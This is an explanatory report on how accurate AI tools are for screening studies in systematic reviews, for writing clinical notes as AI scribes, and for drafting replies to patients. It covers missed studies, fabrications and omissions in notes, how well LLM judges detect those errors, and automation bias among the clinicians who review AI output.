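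The results also depend on which human decision counts as correct. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* tested GPT-4o on a review of treatments for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure or interest. The researchers refined their prompts on 1,045 records, then ran them on 11,939 others and two later updates. GPT-4o kept every study that people eventually included, and would have saved 65 to 85% of the work. But it kept 58 to 100% of the records that people had accepted at the abstract stage. Many of those records turned out to be irrelevant when people read the full text, so dropping them did no harm and saved work.

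Changing only the prompt can greatly change how many relevant studies a model misses and how many irrelevant ones it includes. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts with three models on four reviews.

| Prompts chosen for | Recall | Specificity | Precision | Estimated time saved per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest recall | 98.8% | 8.7% | 14.8% | 1.1–1.2 weeks |
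| Highest F1 | 72.2% | 66.1% | 28.6% | 8.4–8.8 weeks |

In a review with 100 relevant studies, the prompts with the highest F1 would save about seven and a half more weeks but miss about 27 more studies. Few review teams would accept losing three to four relevant studies for each week saved.

Having one model check another's decisions might improve this trade-off. In tests of OLIVER, an open-source screening tool, this made the models' stated confidence much more reliable but improved recall only modestly. More reliable confidence would still help a team that sets a threshold as low as 1.2%.

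Most of these tests used models that are now well over a year old (otto-SR screened with GPT-4.1, according to the UBC Wiki), so current models may miss fewer studies. A team still has to find out how many studies a model misses in the team's own review, where nobody knows in advance which ones should be included.

### Three ways to divide the work

The least risky way to use an AI screener is to have it rank the records by likely relevance and have people read all of them. The AI then causes no omissions unless readers grow careless near the bottom of the list. This saves little reading, but the team can start on the full texts sooner.

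Reviewers save work by stopping before the end of the AI-ranked list, so the AI's ranking excludes the records they don't read. A common rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) cites simulations of stopping after 50. Recall was 53% or lower in the worst 5% of runs, and the most common work saving across the simulations was zero.

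Fifty irrelevant records in a row are weak evidence that a team can stop screening. Suppose 2,000 records remain, 20 of them relevant, and the ranking no longer separates relevant records from irrelevant ones. The chance that the next 50 are all irrelevant is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Callaghan and colleagues want a stopping rule to specify a target recall and the confidence that the team has reached it. The rule should not depend on a setting, such as the 50, that nobody can choose correctly without knowing the outcome.

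A review team can also have one person read every abstract and use the AI as a second screener. The European Food Safety Authority did this in *Literature horizon scan for new scientific data on plants, microorganisms and animals* (2026), with an algorithm trained on 4,472 records from its earlier reports. The algorithm had a recall above 92% and a specificity of about 94%. If the team keeps every record that either screener selects, it loses a relevant study only when both miss it.

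In the most ambitious arrangement, the AI excludes records without anyone reading them. The review *Individual versus group-based interventions* used a tool to exclude 3,065 of its 8,052 records in this way. Any relevant study among them is missed unless reviewers find it another way.

The table compares the arrangements for a search that returns 5,100 records, 100 of them relevant. It uses 0.9 minutes per abstract, an AI specificity of 94% and the human miss rates from the randomised trial. It also assumes that people and the AI make mistakes independently, and that a second look correctly settles any record the human reader excluded but the AI flagged.

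| Arrangement | Hours reading abstracts | Studies missed if AI recall is 95% | Studies missed if AI recall is 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people read everything, with or without AI ranking | 153 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One person reads everything, without AI | 77 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| One person reads everything, AI is second screener | 81 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| AI excludes, two people read the rest | 12 | 7.4 | 35.7 |

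Adding the AI as a second screener adds about four hours to one person's work and removes most of the omissions. Letting the AI exclude records saves another 69 hours but loses about seven more studies, or one for every ten hours saved. The team that would spend 20 hours to avoid missing a study should therefore keep its human reader. If the person's and the AI's errors overlapped as much as possible instead of being independent, the two together would miss 5 studies with an AI recall of 95% and 13.4 with a recall of 66%, which is still no worse than the person alone.

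The 66% recall comes from a product test by Covidence, which makes software for systematic reviews. It built a feature in which a language model read a review's criteria and excluded clearly irrelevant records before anyone saw them. In development, the feature had a recall of 98.6% and reduced screening by about 18%. With test users, average recall was still 98%, but in some reviews it fell as low as 66%. Performance depended heavily on how users had worded their criteria. Covidence could not predict which reviews would have low recall, and it decided not to release the feature.

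Covidence did release a classifier that excludes records unlikely to be randomised controlled trials, a task that is the same in every review. The EPPI Centre in London developed the model for Cochrane, and its recall was above 99% in independent tests. Covidence offers it only for medical and healthcare reviews, because its training data came from biomedical literature, and lets users restore anything it excludes. The company considered having reviewers check every exclusion but decided against it because checking would use up the time the feature saved. This is a vendor's account of its own choices, but few vendors publish a figure as damaging as the 66%.

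### When a missed study changes the result

Recall counts every study equally, but a meta-analysis does not. It gives more weight to studies with more precise results, which are usually the larger ones. If a missed study would have had a share s of the total weight and a result y, and the other studies average P, then including it would have moved the pooled result by

s × (y − P).

Suppose a review misses a study in which a drug lowered blood pressure by 1 point, and the other studies found an average drop of 5 points. If the missed study would have carried 2% of the weight, including it would have reduced the average by only 0.08 points. At 30%, it would have reduced the average by 1.2 points, nearly a quarter of the effect. Missing one large study can therefore lead a review to a wrong conclusion even when missing several small ones would have been harmless.

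There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Affengruber and colleagues searched for research on wrongly excluded studies and found only three that qualified, none of which had measured the effect on a meta-analysis. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Hamilton, Mckenzie and colleagues had researchers repeat the searches, full-text screening and calculations of 10 health reviews from 2020. The repeated steps often gave somewhat different results, but the differences seldom changed the pooled estimates meaningfully. Those differences came from experienced people, however, and an AI might miss different studies.

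otto-SR's reanalysis of 12 Cochrane reviews points the other way. After people had verified its output, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. A small change can push a borderline result across the line for significance, so this doesn't show that the size of any effect changed much. The new results also reflect differences in data extraction. CESAR plans to measure how tools' errors affect meta-analyses, which would fill part of this gap.

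Misses do more harm when they are concentrated in one kind of study. In one case that Affengruber and colleagues describe, English-speaking reviewers wrongly excluded 6 of 53 foreign-language articles. If trials published in other languages tend to have different results, losing them biases the estimate. In another case, pairs of reviewers rejected 11 of 134 eligible publications because the titles and abstracts were uninformative, then recovered all 11 by checking the reference lists of the studies they had included. Checking reference lists can also recover studies that an AI wrongly excludes, but not a study that no included paper cites.

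### Proving that little was missed

In November 2025, Cochrane and three partner organisations jointly published *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025). Their review authors may use AI under human oversight if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour of the review, and must report any use that involves judgement. The statement suggests AI as a second screener for reviews that would otherwise rely on one person.

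Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, go further for Cochrane's rapid reviews, which take shortcuts to save time. They tell review authors not to automate any step fully and to have a person verify all AI output, which rules out excluding records that no person has read. They encourage using AI to recheck records that a single reviewer has excluded.

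According to Cochrane, guidance from March 2026 sorts AI uses into categories. Thomas and Hair put screening in the category "requires validation within the review", which allows a team to use a tool's output if the team tests the tool on its own review and finds it good enough, for example as good as people. Cochrane planned to have CESAR's results in late 2026, but a tool that does well in CESAR could still do badly on a review with unusual or vague criteria.

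A natural test is to read a random sample of the records the AI excluded. Suppose the team has found 100 relevant studies, the AI has excluded 5,000 records, and a sample of 300 exclusions contains nothing relevant. If a share q of the excluded records were relevant, the chance of drawing n records without finding one would be about (1 − q)^n. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With n = 300, the team can be 95% confident only that q is below about 1%. One per cent of 5,000 is 50 missed studies, so recall could be as low as

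100 / (100 + 50) ≈ 67%.

To support a recall of 95%, the team must show that it missed no more than about 5 studies, or 0.105% of the pile. By the rule of three, this requires a sample of roughly 2,850 records with no missed studies among them. But the rule assumes that the pile is much larger than the sample, and here the sample would be more than half the pile. Correcting for this reduces the required sample to about 1,965 records, which is still 39% of the reading the AI was supposed to spare the team. The same correction hardly changes the result for the sample of 300, which still allows for about 48 missed studies.

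The calculation assumes that the sample is random, that all 100 studies found are relevant and that the reader recognises every relevant abstract in the sample. If the reader missed 13.4% of them, as the single reviewers in the trial did, the limit would rise from 50 to about 58. Finding one relevant record among the 300 would raise it to about 79. The result covers only the records that the search returned, not studies missing from the databases.

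Actual checks are often much smaller. *Using GPT‐4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review* describes a review of public policies in which GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 of 43,480 records. Two people read 100 of the exclusions and found no mistakes, and the paper estimates that fewer than 1% were wrong. But its confidence interval extends to 4%, which would be about 1,670 missed studies. GPT-4 kept only 1,738 records, so even if all of them were relevant, recall could have been as low as 51%.

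Recall can be low even when only a small share of exclusions are wrong. *Mapping Integrative Decision-Making Frameworks in Advanced Cancer Care* set a limit of 5% in advance for the share of its automatic exclusions that could be wrong. Reviewers sampled 151 of them and found one eligible record, well within the limit. But in the example with 100 studies found and 5,000 excluded, an error rate of 5% would mean 250 missed studies and a recall of 29%. A limit on this error rate therefore has to account for how many relevant studies the team has found.

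A team can also measure recall directly by having people screen a random set of records and comparing their decisions with the AI's. The rule of three then applies to the relevant studies alone. To support a claim of 95% recall, the set must contain at least 59 relevant studies, and the AI must keep them all. In the search with 100 relevant records among 5,100, people would have to screen about 3,000 to find that many. Many reviews don't contain 59 relevant studies. One of the five reviews on which Gemini, Llama and Qwen were compared had only 20, and keeping all 20 would support a claim of at least 86% recall, but no higher.

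## Clinical notes written by AI scribes

A clinical note is often the only lasting record of a conversation, so a fact missing from it may be lost for good. By contrast, a study that a systematic review misses is still in a database, where someone may find it later.

An AI scribe, often called an ambient scribe because it listens in the background, transcribes the consultation and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a draft note with headings such as history, examination and plan. The clinician then reads, corrects and signs the note. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider health care, distinguishes transcription, which only has to match what people said, from writing the note, which requires judgement about what is relevant and what can safely be left out.

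A fabrication in a note can mislead everyone who treats the patient afterwards. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, describe a telephone consultation in which the clinician said that an examination was impossible. The scribe's note still included a physical examination and described the patient's rash, so a later reader would assume that a clinician had seen the rash.

The next reader of a clinical note has no reason to ask about something it omits, such as a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that a scribe processing both video and sound recorded a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known", so the note both omitted the allergy and falsely stated that none was known.

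Clinicians vary widely in how much of a draft they change. In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports editing data for 960 of them. The physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, but averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of the notes unedited. They may have reviewed those notes carefully and found nothing to change, since they had no concerns about 68% of the 356 drafts they rated for quality.

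Of those 356 drafts, 18% omitted something the physician would have included and 11.5% contained something invented. Serious errors were more evenly divided, with physicians giving one of the top two severity ratings to omissions in seven notes and to inventions in nine. The physicians rated notes from their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, so they may have missed omissions of details they had forgotten.

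### Counting sentences, errors and serious errors

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check notes sentence by sentence. The researchers ran 18 experiments, mostly with different prompts or workflows for GPT-4, and each produced notes for 25 consultations. Two doctors checked each of the 450 notes for sentences that the transcript did not support, which the researchers call hallucinations. They also looked for relevant transcript sentences missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

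The study divides hallucinations into four types. Of these, 43% were outright inventions, 30% denied something relevant, 17% mixed up unrelated topics, and 10% gave a condition a cause that nobody had stated. The study classifies omissions by whether they leave out details of the current problem, the patient's background (including medicines and allergies), or the explanation and plan. It counts either kind of error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

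The headline rates are 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences for hallucinations and 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences for omissions. The omission rate is a little over twice the hallucination rate, but because the denominators differ, this ratio doesn't show how much more common omissions were. The table shows how the comparison changes with the measure.

| Measure | Hallucinations | Omissions | Omissions ÷ hallucinations |
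|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences | 1.47% | 3.45% | 2.3 |
| Number of sentences | 191 | 1,712 | 9.0 |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.80 | 9.0 |
| Share rated major | 44% | 16.7% | 0.4 |
| Number rated major | 84 | 286 | 3.4 |
| Major errors as a share of sentences | 0.65% | 0.58% | 0.9 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. That is true of a single error, since a hallucination was 2.6 times as likely to be major. But the notes contained 3.4 times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Assuming that clinicians catch both kinds equally often, hallucinations would do more harm overall only if a major hallucination did more than 3.4 times as much harm as a major omission.

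The 3.45% omission rate also understates how much relevant information the notes left out, because many sentences in a consultation, such as greetings and small talk, do not belong in a note. If a quarter of the transcript sentences belonged in the notes, about 14% of those sentences were omitted.

The totals also don't describe any one system, because they combine good prompts with bad ones, and one experiment used notes written by clinicians. Those notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's notes but fewer omissions.

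A better prompt could reduce both kinds of error. One revised prompt instructed the model to record all important negative findings, state whether the patient had drug allergies, and mark a problem's status as "unknown" if nobody had mentioned it. Over 25 notes, major hallucinations fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10. Another prompt produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. However, with no major omissions in only 25 notes, the true rate could still be as high as about 11% of notes, and the researchers had refined their prompts over several rounds of such tests. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the original prompts.

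*Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that longer notes tended to have fewer omissions but more false content. Omissions were much more common than false content, so longer notes were more accurate overall, but clinicians had more to read before signing.

### Three commercial scribes on the same consultations

GPT-4 is now an old model. More recently, in the summer of 2026, Fox and colleagues tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations: 57 British recordings with actors as patients, 45 simulated American visits and 40 scripts that the team wrote. The scribes produced 565 notes, because one product writes two versions of each.

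AI models did most of the checking, in three steps.

1. Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times. Eleven passes each looked for one known kind of error, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they proposed 13,678 errors, of which the model rated 5,898 important enough to pursue.
2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately read the full transcript and note for each proposed error, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so.
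3. A third model settled disagreements.

About one in ten proposals was kept, leaving 618 findings in 177 notes (31.3% of all notes). Several findings could describe the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate there were about 265 distinct errors.

The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medicines. One note recorded half the actual dose of paracetamol. Another listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen the patient was taking. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

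Two of the products fabricated examinations in their notes on telephone consultations. One product repeatedly left out the diagnosis the clinician had just explained to the patient. When a clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately changed the suggestion to a wrist brace, two products recorded the splint as treatment given.

The scribes also invented details that were missing from the audio or inaudible. One recorded a patient's inaudible name as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. None of the scribes had access to patient records, which could have supplied names and other details. If invented identities and dates are not counted as errors, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

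Two clinicians checked samples of the findings. One, a study author, upheld 20 of 21, and the other, an independent clinician, upheld all 12. But the samples also included 13 unlabeled proposed errors that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 genuine. The models may have applied a stricter standard than clinicians do, or clinicians may tend to agree with any error they are shown. The samples are too small and one-sided to show which explanation is right.

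### Why published error rates diverge

Fox and colleagues tested how much the reviewer's standard affects the result by reviewing 115 of the notes, with 1,295 proposed errors, again under a more lenient instruction. They told the model to accept a proposed error, even a minor or arguable one, if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record.

| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors accepted | Notes with at least one accepted error |
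|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The measured error rate for the same notes therefore ranges from 28% to 97%, depending on the reviewer and its instructions. The rate depends on how serious a mistake must be to count, so neither extreme is the true rate.

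A strict standard also changes the mix of errors. In the full set of notes, the models accepted 32.2% of proposed errors in doses and measurements, 24.6% of proposed fabrications and only 6.1% of proposed omissions. A reviewer can look up a dose in the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the models had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

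This helps explain why omissions were only 23.1% of the verified findings, compared with 54 to 86% of the errors in three earlier audits by human reviewers. The search for omissions produced 1,284 candidates, of which 78 were verified. If they had been accepted at the same rate as fabrications, about 316 would have been verified, and omissions would have been the largest class.

Clinicians disagree about errors too. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians assessed the same 30 summaries of hospital discharge letters. The median agreement between pairs of clinicians was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed least about medication.

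Error rates are also hard to compare because studies use different units. The notes in Asgari's study averaged about 29 sentences. If each sentence had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, about 35% of notes would contain at least one, so rates of 1.47% per sentence and 35% per note could describe the same scribe. Surveys count people instead. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey about an outpatient trial had seen hallucinations, which doesn't show how many notes contained them.

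Results can be much closer when studies use the same unit. Fox and colleagues found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes, and physicians in Taylor and colleagues' pilot reported an omission in 18% of notes, though the two studies used very different reviewers.

Buyers have little protection against these differences. NHS England tells organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions. But Fox and colleagues reviewed guidance from Britain, Australia and the United States and found no standard for measuring that rate. A supplier can therefore report a low rate by defining errors narrowly.

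### Testing AI judges with planted errors

Checking every note takes up clinicians' time, so developers also use LLM judges, which are language models that read the transcript and the note and report problems. In a companion study, Fox and colleagues tested whether these judges detect omissions.

The researchers first needed notes with known errors. Public collections pair consultations with notes written by clinicians, but an AI audit of 98 of these notes found at least one important difference from the transcript in every note. The researchers therefore built their answer key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each consultation without seeing the note, and three AI critics checked the list. The researchers then used the list to repair the clinician's note. They tested this method on consultations for which people had already listed 650 facts, and it recovered 646 of them.

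Each pair in the benchmark has a repaired note and a copy with one planted error. The copy omits a fact in 298 of the 500 pairs and adds or alters one in the other 202. Two models graded each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. When models graded the same details without written criteria, their grades agreed barely more often than chance would predict. Agreement rose to 0.66 on the scale described above when they had written criteria.

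Removing a fact from a clinical note was harder than expected because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. 44% of attempts to completely remove a fact failed the checks. The benchmark therefore includes some omissions that leave a fragment of the fact and some that leave a full restatement elsewhere in the note.

The main measure compares the scores that a judge gives to the two notes in a pair:

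paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties.

A judge that guesses at random scores 0.5. The researchers tested eight versions of a simple judge, all using the same GPT model. The versions differed in whether the judge checked completeness as well as accuracy, gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and answered once or eight times.

The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The best version on omissions gave the lower score to the note with the omission in 43% of pairs and tied in 41%, which comes to about 0.63 counting ties as half. It did better when the missing fact was critical (0.68) than when it was peripheral (0.57).

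In ordinary use, a judge sees only one note and has no correct copy to compare it with. Under these conditions, the best version of the judge flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of notes without one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Another version flagged 42.3% of notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of notes without one.

### Remedies that failed

Telling the judge to check for completeness made it flag more notes, both flawed and clean. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no made it flag fewer of both. Combining eight answers raised paired discrimination slightly, but the judge still didn't reliably flag more flawed notes than clean ones.

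The researchers also tried to improve a judge that their company already used. Removing the line "omissions are NOT errors" from its instructions did not help. Adding an explicit instruction to report omissions raised the share of flawed notes flagged from 16.4% to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate did not rise, but it was already 12.1%, and paired discrimination reached only 0.56.

Finally, they used a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. The rewritten prompts did better on the consultations used to select them, but not on 47 others that the researchers had set aside. One of these prompts told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check them one by one, but the judge had to answer without reasoning first, so it could not follow that instruction.

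### Why a gap may be hard to see

AbsenceBench offers a possible explanation. Models in that study found inserted lines far more reliably than deleted ones. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because the models rely on attention, the mechanism by which they draw on relevant passages in a text, and a deleted line leaves nothing in the copy to attend to.

Putting a marker that read "missing line" wherever something had been deleted raised the models' average F1 scores across poems, number sequences and code changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%.

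This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also makes the task easier by showing where to look. Markers wouldn't solve the problem in clinical notes, because anyone who could place them would already know what was missing.

All the models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, and the AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still has only 2025 models at the top of its list. Chen and colleagues' test with planted errors provides some evidence from a newer model, GPT-5.1. On answer keys built from simple rules, GPT-5.1 caught added entries 28 percentage points more often than chance, but recovered deleted ones only 4 points more often than chance.

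### Listing the facts before checking the note

The remedy that helped was to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues tested two ways of doing this.

The first works in separate steps. A model reads only the transcript and lists the medical facts, about 39 per consultation. A second step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. The system then checks whether each fact is in the note, and flags the note if any critical fact is missing. It flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of clean notes.

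The second is the prompt that the optimising program had written, this time with the judge allowed to reason. The judge lists and checks the facts in a single call, then scores the note, and any score below ten counts as a flag. It caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones. For critical omissions alone, it caught 58.9%, compared with 39.7% for the separate steps.

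If 18% of notes have an omission, as in the Davis pilot, a clinic that produces 1,000 notes would have about 180 with an omission.

| Method | Notes flagged | Flagged notes with an omission | Precision | Notes with an undetected omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight simple judges | 68 | 15 | 22% | 165 |
| Separate steps | 66 | 44 | 67% | 136 |
| Single call with reasoning | 117 | 66 | 57% | 114 |

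Even the better method misses nearly two thirds of the omissions, leaving the clinician to find them. The single call costs about $46 per 1,000 notes and the separate steps about $450. But a flag from the separate steps specifies the missing fact, such as a clindamycin allergy, so the clinician can check the note for it. The single call gives only a low score, so the clinician has to reread the note to find out why.

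Most of the improvement came from judging each fact separately. When the researchers gave a simple judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

How the system combines those verdicts also affects how many flawed notes it catches. One missing fact out of 38 lowers the share of facts present by less than three percentage points, and clean notes often lack a few minor facts too. On the 47 consultations set aside for testing, a threshold on that share caught 7.6% of flawed notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

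Neither method reliably caught an omission when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The separate steps caught none of the 57 such cases, and the single call caught four. In nearly all 57, the fact appeared under a different heading. A clinician who reads the whole note would still find it, so these omissions may matter least. But someone who reads only the allergy list, for example, would miss an allergy mentioned in the plan.

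Checking a note for facts from the transcript is also a poor way to find fabrications, because a note can contain every true fact and still include an invented one. On added or altered facts, the share of facts present gave a paired discrimination of only 0.66, worse than all eight simple judges, while the single call scored 0.98. A clinic using the separate steps would need another judge for fabrications.

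Listing facts can make notes worse when a model is writing them rather than checking them. In one experiment by Asgari and colleagues, GPT-4 extracted the facts from each transcript before drafting the note. Across 25 notes, this method produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 with an ordinary structured prompt. A fact left off the list can't reach the note, whereas a checker that leaves one off only fails to check whether the note includes it.

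### How far the results apply

The eight simple judges had to answer without reasoning, in at most 1,024 tokens (several hundred words). Fox and colleagues chose these limits to match the usual cost and speed of such checks. With more room to reason, one judge improved from 0.57 to 0.67 on omissions, still well below the 0.79 from separate verdicts. The judges also became better at spotting added and altered facts, so the gap between the two kinds of error did not close.

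One version of a simple judge from Google's Gemini family did better, catching 19 to 21% of notes with an omission while wrongly flagging only 1 to 4% of clean ones, so a simple judge can be of some use. With Gemini, the separate steps caught only 5.6 percentage points more flawed notes than the simple judge at the same false-alarm rate. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so it is unclear whether Gemini did better because of the model or the reasoning.

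The planted errors may also have favoured the methods that list facts, because the researchers built the benchmark in much the same way. They counter that a separate procedure with different prompts ranked the pairs about as well. They also had a physician review ten notes on which the separate steps and the best simple judge disagreed, without telling the physician which method had given which verdict. The physician agreed with the separate steps every time, but was also an author of the study.

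The results were less clear when the researchers ran both methods on 261 real notes from the three commercial products, 87 of which had a verified omission. The separate steps flagged 51.7% of those 87 notes and 22.4% of the rest, while the single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real omissions that the strict review had rejected. After the researchers reset the single call's threshold on these notes, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with verified omissions and 5.2% of the rest. A clinic would also have to set its own threshold using notes that people have checked. Before using the flags to estimate how many of its notes have omissions, it would need to know the rates of both missed omissions and false alarms.

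The researchers work for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, and designed the separate-steps method themselves. They released the benchmark, prompts and most of the judges' verdicts, so others can repeat the main tests. They withheld the text of the commercial notes because of the products' terms of service.

### What the signing clinician can add

The clinician who signs a note was at the consultation and may remember what a transcript missed or garbled. People may also be less likely than AI judges to overlook omissions.

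Fox and colleagues suggest checking five things before signing a note: allergies and medicines, any examination the note describes, the patient's identity, the diagnosis the clinician gave, and any plan the note presents as already carried out. Like the lists of facts, these checks give the reader something definite to look for.

A fixed list cannot cover facts specific to one visit, such as a patient's remark about weight loss, so the clinician still has to remember those without help. Fox and colleagues did not measure how many errors clinicians catch when they sign scribe notes at their usual speed, with or without the list.

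## AI-drafted replies to patients

AI also drafts replies to patients' messages, and researchers have measured how many errors in these drafts clinicians catch before sending them. Nearly 90% of American health systems have a patient portal, a website where patients can write to their doctors. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, report that the pandemic raised the number of messages to more than two and a half times its earlier level, and that the number has stayed high. Some portals now use a language model to draft a reply, which the clinician can send unchanged, edit or ignore.

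Both fabrications and omissions can harm the patient. A false statement may lead a patient to take the wrong drug, and a patient may stay at home if the reply omits "go to the emergency department now". Patients usually can't tell that a reply is wrong, so only the clinician reviewing the draft is likely to catch the error.

### Four faulty drafts in a simulated inbox

In 2025 Joshua Biro and colleagues tested this filter on 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area. According to Biro and Ratwani's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, each physician reviewed 18 AI-written drafts in a simulated inbox, and four of the drafts contained errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two had harmful omissions. One did not convey how urgent a possible blood clot was. The other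 treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug and never mentioned diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors in the AI drafts, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Between 35 and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without edits, so at least another fifth must have edited it but left the error in. Only one physician corrected all four errors.

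Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 95% of the physicians nevertheless found the drafts helpful, 90% trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. Lijo's AI reviewer behaved similarly when told that errors were rarer than they were.

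### Do people overlook omissions more often?

Physicians in Biro's study caught omissions almost as often as false statements, whereas AI judges are much worse at finding omissions. Five physicians caught the ketoacidosis omission. Since the group missed about two thirds of the errors overall, about seven must have caught each of the other three. That gives a catch rate of roughly 35% for the false statements and 30% for the omissions.

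The difference is about two catches out of 40, and the study is too small to show that the rates are equal. Even if all 80 judgements were independent, the true catch rate for omissions could be anywhere from 25 percentage points below the rate for false statements to 15 points above it.

The choice of errors also matters, because there were only two of each kind. Doctors are trained to recognise a blood clot or ketoacidosis, but they can easily skim past a misspelled drug name. The physicians also had little text to compare with the draft. Patients' messages in a study described below averaged about 70 to 110 words, whereas the consultations in Asgari's study averaged about 110 sentences. An omission could therefore be much harder to find in a scribe's note than in a reply.

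Reviewers caught a larger share of omissions in other studies. Fox and colleagues cite one in which clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, and another in which 12 radiologists found an average of 61.8%. The radiologists had an easier task, because they were looking for missing words that the rest of the report could reveal. Neither figure comes with a matching rate for false statements, so they don't show whether people overlook omissions or false statements more often.

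In discussing a separate test of AI scribes, Biro and Ratwani write that missing content can be harder to spot than incorrect content. The 44 draft notes in that test contained 127 errors, most commonly omissions. But how often a scribe makes an error doesn't show how often a physician misses it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can lead people to act on a system's wrong advice or overlook a problem the system fails to flag. A physician reviewing a drafted reply could make the first mistake by approving a false statement and the second by not noticing a missing warning.

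*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how 27 radiologists responded to wrong advice when rating 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Number of readers | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
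|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Some of the gap in the table comes from correct suggestions raising accuracy, so the table overstates the harm from wrong ones. No one read the images without a suggestion, so the two effects can't be separated. The researchers also made 30% of the test suggestions wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would get wrong, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

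*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a smaller study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. A draft reply that leaves out a warning resembles a system that fails to raise an alert. A physician who might have thought of ketoacidosis when writing from scratch might miss it after reading a plausible draft about stomach viruses. Biro's study could not test this because it had no group writing without drafts.

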